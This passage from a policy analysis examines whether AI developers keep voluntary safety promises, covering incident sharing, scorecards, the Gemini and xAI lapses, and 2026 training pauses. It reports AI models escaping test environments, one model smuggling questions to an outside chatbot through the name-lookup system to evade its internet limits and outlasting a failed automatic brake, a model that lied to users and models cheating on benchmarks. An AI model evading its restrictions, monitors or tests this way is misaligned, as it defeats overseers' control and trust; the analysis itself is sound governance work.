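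There is no public record of OpenAI warning other Forum members about the breach before the news came out, though it may have done so in confidence. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times that tests should measure how agents complete their tasks as well as whether they do. Other developers could have acted on that lesson in August.

The Australian government called the disclosure inadequate and ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. Piper Alderman reports that the review recommends the government consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, and cyber incidents involving agents, within a fixed time. It also recommends looking at changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. One proposal, according to Știrile ProTV, is a separate offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm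 by their models. The government has accepted the recommendations but has not decided how quickly companies would have to report or which incidents would count.

Criminal penalties could discourage the reports that the government wants. OpenAI found the breach itself. Albanese then rebuked the company at the United Nations, and a criminal offence was proposed. Another company with a similar incident might decide to report faster, since much of the criticism concerned the delay, or it might decide that saying nothing is safer when the victim hasn't noticed.

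The review therefore also recommends exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia's "limited use" rules already restrict how the authorities can use certain information against a company that disclosed it voluntarily. A parliamentary committee wants to extend these rules to frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman notes that the government didn't mention these rules when it announced its planned law.

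Such protection should cover only the report, so that a regulator can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere and a company can't escape responsibility for a serious breach just by confessing first. Legal protection doesn't prevent embarrassment, so companies could report near misses that harmed nobody to a neutral body that removes company names, much as aviation's confidential reporting schemes do. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it may still be easy to guess who was involved, so the body might have to wait until it has several similar cases and describe them together.

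The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that near misses should be shared through voluntary channels, and that governments should require reports only of clearly defined, more serious incidents. It argues that vague rules produce so many reports that officials overlook the important ones. It also warns that companies will tell their rivals less about problems if doing so triggers a legal duty to tell the regulator. Both arguments are reasonable, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would have to report fewer incidents to the authorities. A near miss can be the only warning before a disaster, and under a purely voluntary scheme the company decides whether to tell anyone about it.

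### What the Paris call adds

The Paris call of November 2026, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes a clause on sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". The clause covers sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. Precursor signals would include at least some near misses, which the Forum's agreement doesn't mention.

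The wording is weak, however. The signatories commit to information sharing in general, but on incidents they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and say they will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The clause on incidents sets no deadline, names no recipient and doesn't define a serious incident. Developers use firmer language elsewhere in the declaration, where they commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks and to having ways of shutting models down. All the signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which should be easier than sharing incidents because test results are less embarrassing than accidents.

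The Dutch copy lists nine companies, one fewer than BetaKit counted. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are also members of the Forum. The other six, including Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, have signed a declaration in favour of sharing but don't belong to the Forum, which has a working channel for it. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members, and it was still working on this in May. There is no public record of an outside company taking part by early December. Including the Paris signatories would be a practical way to start, but Forum members Amazon, Google and Meta, which haven't signed the declaration, would have to agree to share with them.

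### Members who only receive

Even companies with no fear of courts or journalists may prefer to receive others' discoveries without sharing their own. Suppose each of six members has one discovery. A member that shares its discovery loses 3 units of value, in staff time and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 1. If all six share, each receives 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. If one member withholds its discovery while the others share, it gains 5 and the others gain only 1 each. If all six withhold their discoveries for this reason, none of them gains anything.

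Withholding discoveries from members that never provide any would give those members a reason to share. But a company that reports no discoveries may have none, and cutting it off would leave its users exposed to weaknesses that the other members know about. A quota would not work well either, because members could meet it with trivial reports. The Forum warns that too much low-value information burdens the people who receive it.

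A better rule would require every member to run the same tests on each new model and send in the results, good or bad. A missing result would then be obvious, and a company with nothing to report could prove it. This works for known dangers, but the tests can't show that a member has found a new danger and kept it quiet.

Free riding can also reduce safety research, leaving fewer discoveries to share. If a company can rely on Anthropic or Google to find the next jailbreak, it may employ fewer people to look for jailbreaks itself. But an accident at one developer can hurt the whole industry's business, so the companies that find the most problems have some reason to warn a rival that gives them nothing in return.

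## Can public pressure make a developer keep its promises?

A developer that keeps a safety discovery to itself, or skips a test it promised to run, usually breaks no law, and a voluntary body can't fine it much. The main remaining threat is a social sanction, a penalty that other people impose through the company's reputation.

### How a broken promise becomes expensive

Suppose a developer promises to publish its safety test results on the day it releases a model, then releases the model without them. Because the promise was clear and anyone can see that the results are missing, a journalist or a watchdog group writes about it. Some readers then respond in ways that hurt the developer's revenue or hiring, such as buying from a rival or turning down a job.

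The sanction fails if any of these steps fails. If the developer had only promised to be "transparent", it could argue that it had kept its word. If it had promised to run the tests but not to publish the results, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had run them.

Public pressure can be unreliable even when each step it depends on is fairly likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people agree the promise was broken, a 50% chance that the breach becomes visible, a 70% chance that somebody publicises it and a 50% chance that the audience reacts. All four happen only 14% of the time. In the worked example of a race, a developer gained 13 by rushing past a careful rival. To deter it, the audience's reaction would have to cause a loss of about 93, nearly the whole prize of 100. If every developer had to publish its results on a fixed date, making every breach visible, the chance would double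 to 28% and the necessary loss would fall to about 46. A voluntary body can't do much about how audiences react, but it can write clear promises and set publication dates.

### Who can make it pay

Employees can pressure a developer into making a promise, but they may not be able to make the developer keep it. They can leave, refuse to work on a project or tell outsiders what is happening, and recruits can go elsewhere. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that Google later fired employees who protested against a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and that it dropped the promise in early 2025.

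Customers can switch to a rival, which is easiest when the rival's model is about as good. But some customers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks.

Investors can withhold capital or pay less for shares, but they have shown little sign of doing so. In autumn 2024, former employees and board members of AI companies warned a US Senate committee that pressure to earn a return on huge investments would undermine voluntary promises. A few weeks later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, up from $86 billion (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Anthropic sold shares to the public in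 November 2026, two months after one of its researchers resigned with a warning that spread worldwide (Zvi, *AI #195*). A stock market listing may still give promises more weight, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them.

Legislators can end the companies' freedom to regulate themselves. Wildeford considers this implicit threat one of the main reasons to take voluntary commitments seriously, but the threat works only if governments and the public are paying attention. Courts can add to the pressure because they often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A safety practice that began as a promise by a few developers could eventually count against a developer that never made that promise.

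Fellow members of a voluntary body can criticise a company, stop sharing information with it or expel it. In the earlier example of six members with one discovery each, expulsion would leave a member that shares its discovery worse off by 2 and a member that only receives worse off by 5. Expulsion is therefore a better threat against free riders than against members that contribute but cut corners elsewhere. Expulsion would also release a company from its remaining promises. There is no public record of the Frontier Model Forum expelling a member. Members do have a motive to act, because one company's accident can damage the reputation of all, as nuclear and chemical companies have learned.

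### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
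- reward outsiders who report faults;
- label AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House created no system for checking whether the companies did any of this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

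The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Giving Palantir full points instead of none would account for the difference. The next weakest category was rewards for outsiders who report faults, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave a government nonpublic information, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority.

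The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so most of that half passed without doing anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum deserves little credit for this gap, because its members are among the largest developers and have the resources to document what they do, while some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all.

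These scores measure what a company has published, so a company gets a zero if it guards its weights well but doesn't describe how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish any of this, and describing their security in detail could help thieves. Other scores were generous because of vague wording. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. There are also no comparable scores from before July 2023 to show whether a company that scored 80% was already doing most of those things.

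The companies gave more positive accounts of their own conduct. All seven original signatories told Miller in 2024 that they were testing their models internally and externally, although none used the word "audit". That September, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said companies had kept their promise to publish a model card (a document describing a model's tests and performance) with each major new system, but six months later Google released its most capable model without one.

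### Google's late report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised governments that they would be open about their models' risks and about who outside their companies tested the models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". When journalists asked in early April where the model card was, Google replied that it would publish one once the model was generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller report at the end of the month.

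On 29 August, 60 members of the UK parliament published an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments. The letter cannot have prompted the safety report, which had already been public for four months. The criticism in April may have prompted it, because Google published the report about two months earlier than it had indicated, before the model became generally available in June. But the report may simply have been ready.

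Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. The embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro might explain the improvement, but so might the European Union's documentation duties for new general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August. Google's labeling of Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows how a developer can escape a promise about releases. As long as Google called that model experimental, it could argue that the real release was still to come, even though millions of people could already use the model.

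### xAI's missed deadline

xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed xAI's framework among a flurry of new ones and took this as a sign that the industry was serious. But xAI's document was a draft for future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months.

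xAI missed the 10 May deadline for publishing its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out and the press reported it, but xAI still did not publish the framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. xAI published its framework on 20 August, more than three months late, together with a model card for Grok 4.

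Criticism from the watchdog and the press was therefore not enough to make xAI keep its promise in May. By August, researchers at rival companies had also criticized xAI, but at the end of July it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the added criticism and the code. Legal requirements explain xAI's behavior at least as well as public pressure does, and they also fit a wider pattern. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

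### What scorecards add

The Institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety" (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities). The experts used evidence on 37 indicators from public material up to 3 June and from a survey that five of the companies answered. They chose how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

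| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions of the index, only Meta improved. Small changes in score mean little, because the Institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. OpenAI, for example, lost its C+ over a difference of 0.03. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss, and xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety.

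An overall grade can also hide an important broken promise. Between the two editions, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The reviewers criticised the withdrawal, but Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01 and it stayed in first place.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some merit. One indicator, for example, scores companies on whether they prevent customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once anyone can download it. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy however it distributes its models, and Z.ai, which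 also releases open-weight models, scored higher. A broader concern is that several members of the panel are well known for their warnings about advanced AI. The Institute also concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Institute, believes the index changes behaviour. He told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), he cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. He may be right, but he is assessing his own project. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December edition and five of nine for the July one, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

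Another long-running scorecard offers little evidence that publicity steadily makes companies more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much developers disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Harder criteria and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14, may explain part of the fall.

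Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions that attackers had hidden in material the models were reading. For a customer who wants an agent to read untrusted emails, such a result is much more useful than a C grade for the whole company. The tracker can't show, however, whether a developer completed its promised tests or ignored a warning from its staff.

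### The resignations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. On 14 September, Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a similar warning.

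Several well-known researchers had resigned over safety before. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in 2024 and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists five such cases from 2024 to February 2026. It notes that Coxon left two months before he was due to receive his company shares, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a publicity stunt.

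Another difference, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, is that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

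In the following days, Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown and made his pledge on embedded evaluators four days after the resignation, and OpenAI confirmed the planned standards body three days later.

Coxon's resignation clearly caused some of the attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public interest after Coxon's post, and says the chief executives' statements increased it further. It is much harder to show that the resignation caused the companies' promises. Hassabis had proposed the standards body in July. Anthropic named Accenture as its evaluator ten days after Coxon resigned, but the two companies had probably started negotiating earlier, since they could hardly have agreed a billion-dollar programme in ten days. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some evaluations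 during the summer, after their models broke into real computer systems.

Coxon thought that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made slowdown agreements between American developers more viable, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Leike's resignation two years earlier came without such an attack and produced no joint call for a slowdown. Most plausibly, the attack made the companies willing to act and Coxon's resignation made it awkward for them to wait. Nobody outside the companies can say whether they would have made the same promises a month later.

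### When pressure fails

Google's missing model card and xAI's missed deadline were easy to notice because the promises came with dates or documents. Outsiders can't see when a developer secretly shortens its tests, so the public depends on employees to report it, and companies can make it risky for them to talk. NDTV reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement with OpenAI that would have kept him from voicing his concerns. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former insider. A voluntary body could require members to give up such agreements where safety is concerned, which would not harm members that keep their promises.

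A vague promise is hard to enforce even when everyone can see what the company does. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it was met, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and be followed by a public report after, say, six months. Precise promises would also make scorecards more useful, since reviewers could check whether a company had done what it promised instead of judging how well it described its work. But companies negotiate the wording themselves, and the ones most likely to break a promise have the most reason to keep it vague.

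Some developers have little to lose from public criticism. xAI has received poor grades on two scorecards and continues to release models. Its customers may care more about price or performance, or may prefer a model that refuses less. Public pressure therefore has the most effect on companies that market themselves as responsible, such as Anthropic. If it slows them down but doesn't affect xAI, it can shift the lead towards the developer that cares least about safety.

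Political leaders can also make the threat of legislation less credible. The Straits Times reported in mid-September that President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", while Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible". An American developer that expects no new federal law has less to fear from a scandal. Six companies still signed the White House accord two weeks later, so Trump's dismissal did not stop them from wanting to look careful. Governments elsewhere can also act, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

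Public pressure can also hurt companies that disclose their own failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic drew headlines by announcing that their models had broken out of test environments. A rival that had the same problem and kept quiet would have avoided that attention. Even the safety index can penalize disclosure, because one of its indicators covers publicly reported incidents. The index also scores companies on how they responded and, elsewhere, on openness, which reduces the penalty without removing it.

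Suppose that bad publicity does 10 units of harm to a developer that announces an incident, and 40 units to one that hides it and is found out. The developer does better by hiding the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. If critics went easier on companies that reported promptly, so that announcing did only 4 units of harm, hiding would be the better choice only when the chance was below 10%. A voluntary body could encourage prompt reporting by publicly crediting members that report an incident within a few days, and reserving its harshest statements for incidents that somebody else uncovers.

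## Will developers stop or shut down systems they find unsafe?

A developer that reports an incident loses some goodwill, but one that halts a training run or withdraws a model loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors. Developers will therefore be tempted to reinterpret a shutdown commitment when they have to honour it, so whether they keep it depends heavily on its wording.

Suppose a developer promises to "pause if a model proves dangerous", and its testers then find that a new model can break into hospital networks. Managers can argue that the model isn't dangerous because filters will block such requests. They can delay the launch but let staff go on using the model, or they can pause for a weekend. None of this would clearly break the promise. A usable promise has to settle five things:

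- the trigger, such as a score above 40% in a named hacking test;
- who decides whether a model has reached the trigger;
- what stops: training, internal use, release or all three;
- what the developer must show before it restarts;
- who outside the company can check that the work has stopped.

A promise that covers only release does not address harm that systems cause during internal testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and some of them used a model that OpenAI had never released.

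### What developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence. The clause, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gave a fairly clear typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would have judged both those odds and whether the rival shared its values, so it could have refused to help even a rival that it agreed was close to success.

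The promise does not appear in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The remaining commitment is weaker. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman accepts that OpenAI may at times have to solve safety problems with governments and other projects before it moves forward, but he also reserves the right to change course.

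Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models' abilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. A later version let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a rival had already passed the same threshold without them. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause or delay, and Anthropic now promises to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

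Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. In an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic similarly argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could make everyone less safe. Chris Painter, who directs policy at METR, found the February change understandable, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

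Anthropic's argument is sound but incomplete. A developer that is careful alone does badly in most models of a race, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The main difference by 2026 was probably that the pledge had come closer to requiring a real sacrifice. The new condition is also self-defeating, because if Anthropic led by two months and stopped, after two months it would have no lead and so no duty to stay stopped.

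In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below a level that each company would define as intolerable. The promise has no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic is still a signatory, although it has withdrawn a more precise promise to stop. The weakness of the Seoul text is that each company sets its own limit and judges its own models, so a company can comply by setting the limit high.

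OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks both allow for weaker safeguards if rivals don't adopt similar ones. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google's 2025 framework, which is looser, describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

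The Paris declaration of November 2026 has the widest scope. In the text on Government.nl, developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including those still in training or used only by the company's own staff. The promise covers only what is "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, a limit that matters for signatories such as Mistral. A larger gap is that the clause doesn't say when a developer must shut a model down. It requires developers to have the means to do so but not to use them, although BetaKit summarised it as a promise to shut systems down when things go awry. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

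| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | a safety-conscious rival is likely to succeed within two years | OpenAI | competition with that rival | nothing specified |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 (pledge withdrawn in 2026) | abilities outrun the required safeguards | Anthropic | training or release | the required safeguards |
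| Seoul commitments, 2024 | risk that the company cannot keep below its own limit | each company | development and release | risk below the limit |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | a "Critical" ability | OpenAI | development | safeguards fit for that level |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | none | nobody named | whatever the developer can shut down | nothing specified |

None of these texts gives an outsider the right to check that work has stopped.

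### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI has stopped work several times, usually without a precise promise that required it to. In July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the tests before its internal launch had not covered. OpenAI wrote new tests, began to monitor the model's whole course of action instead of single steps, and then restored limited access.

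After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work job by job. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework.

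OpenAI announced the larger pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause once a model reached the Critical level. Whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on how much work it had to stop. A significant number of Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August, but others were running in environments that met the new security requirements. On a strict reading, all development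 of Astra should have halted. OpenAI could answer that the pause was meant to put safeguards in place, and that the jobs that were running had them.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored, and research was also delayed. A company that only wanted to look careful could have found a less demanding way to do it.

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer after its own models broke into real computer systems during tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

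### A switch that did not work

Under a rule in OpenAI's August announcement, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a usable commitment should.

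The rule was about a month old when a model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. The model was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and hid questions to a public chatbot in its requests to that system. It tested this method by asking for the capital of France, and after the chatbot replied, it sent 18 more questions.

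Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report. The first answer from outside arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. An automatic brake failed to end the run, and staff stopped it by hand at 12:34. If the 30-minute rule applied, as the alert level suggests, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35, two hours before they stopped it.

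According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's report attributed part of the delay to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all, because the automatic system had not stopped it. Human judgement is of little use as a backup if people take the automatic system's failure to act as a sign that nothing is wrong.

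Infobae notes that on the day OpenAI published its report, the head of New York's city council introduced bills that would require an off switch in every AI system sold in the city. OpenAI already had a switch, which would have satisfied most of the Paris clause even on the morning it failed. Infobae also observes that an automatic switch will sometimes stop work over a false alarm, while one that waits for a person is only as fast as that person. Developers could reduce the problem by regularly testing their switches on harmless runs and publishing how long each stop took.

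### The September pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI ended the affected run and promised not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced this on 25 September. According to conditions quoted in Business Standard, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red teaming before restarting. A spokesperson was vaguer in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, saying the company would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements.

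OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts on the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only afterwards, so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI's statement about the restart mentions training and internal use, so customers seem to have kept their access throughout.

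OpenAI used the pause to look for problems. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a persistent agent could find a difficult route.

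On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Fladgate reports that in tests the model was good at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance the model's persistence in finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, and that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". By December, Gray Swan's safety tracker included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had a replacement within about ten weeks.

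Anyone could verify that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but the public had only the companies' word for the training pauses. METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside OpenAI until 11 August, but they were there to test its monitoring system, and the embedded assessors that OpenAI named in November arrived after both pauses had ended. This is not evidence that the pauses were fictitious, and a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident in order to announce one. But rivals could not have relied on the pauses, because they could not know what had stopped or for how long.

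In all these cases the developer also decided for itself when to stop, what to stop and when to restart, usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI later described this as a general policy, promising in September to respond to unacceptable risks, if necessary by slowing or stopping work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard". The promise depends on OpenAI being willing to conclude that it cannot safeguard a system well enough.

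### Stopping together

The most detailed plan for a joint stop is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It proposes that when one developer gets a dangerous test result, the others should pause as well. OpenAI's finding about Astra on 7 August 2026 shows how the plan's five steps would work.

1. A developer or an outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's tests gave preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.
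2. The developer pauses training of the model and of similar ones, and delays their release. It also restricts access to similar models that are already on sale and stops publishing related research. OpenAI did part of this.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models. Under the scheme, Anthropic and Google would have stopped work on any model that resembled Astra. There is no public record that either did so because of Astra.
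4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and its monitoring.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which should preferably be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. OpenAI decided by itself that it had done enough, and released Astra in early September, about four weeks after the finding.

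The hardest part is deciding which models are similar. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power, but leave the question open. None of these predicts hacking ability very well. It might be better for each rival to run the test that Astra had failed, pause until it had a result, and stay paused only if its own model failed too.

The narrower rule would also be fairer to careful developers. If Anthropic had to stop because of OpenAI's model even though its own was safe, it would gain nothing from its care. In the earlier worked example, the threat of a shutdown discouraged rushing far more when the careful rival could carry on and win the customers. Alaga and Schuett argue that the wider pause has an advantage, because developers who suffer from each other's failures have a reason to share safety discoveries. The narrower rule would weaken that incentive,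 though a developer whose model also failed would still have it.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces it.

| Version | Who watches for breaches | How the others find out | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | the public and whistleblowers | published results | each developer |
| Pausing agreement | the other developers | the developer tells them | the developers together |
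| Mutual auditor | the auditor | the auditor tells them | the auditor |
| Legal requirement | a regulator | the regulator tells them | the regulator |

The Astra case was closest to voluntary pausing, except that only one developer paused. Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the most feasible version and the least desirable. A developer that has paused because of another developer's model will want to restart before the others, and nothing prevents it from doing so.

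A pausing agreement adds contractual penalties, but a developer can decide to pay them. Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million a week and the penalty for breaking it is a flat $300 million. If the developer expects a six-week pause, carrying on saves it $600 million and costs it $300 million in penalties. A penalty of $150 million for every week of unauthorised work would deter it however long the pause lasted. Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue but doubt that developers would sign such a contract.

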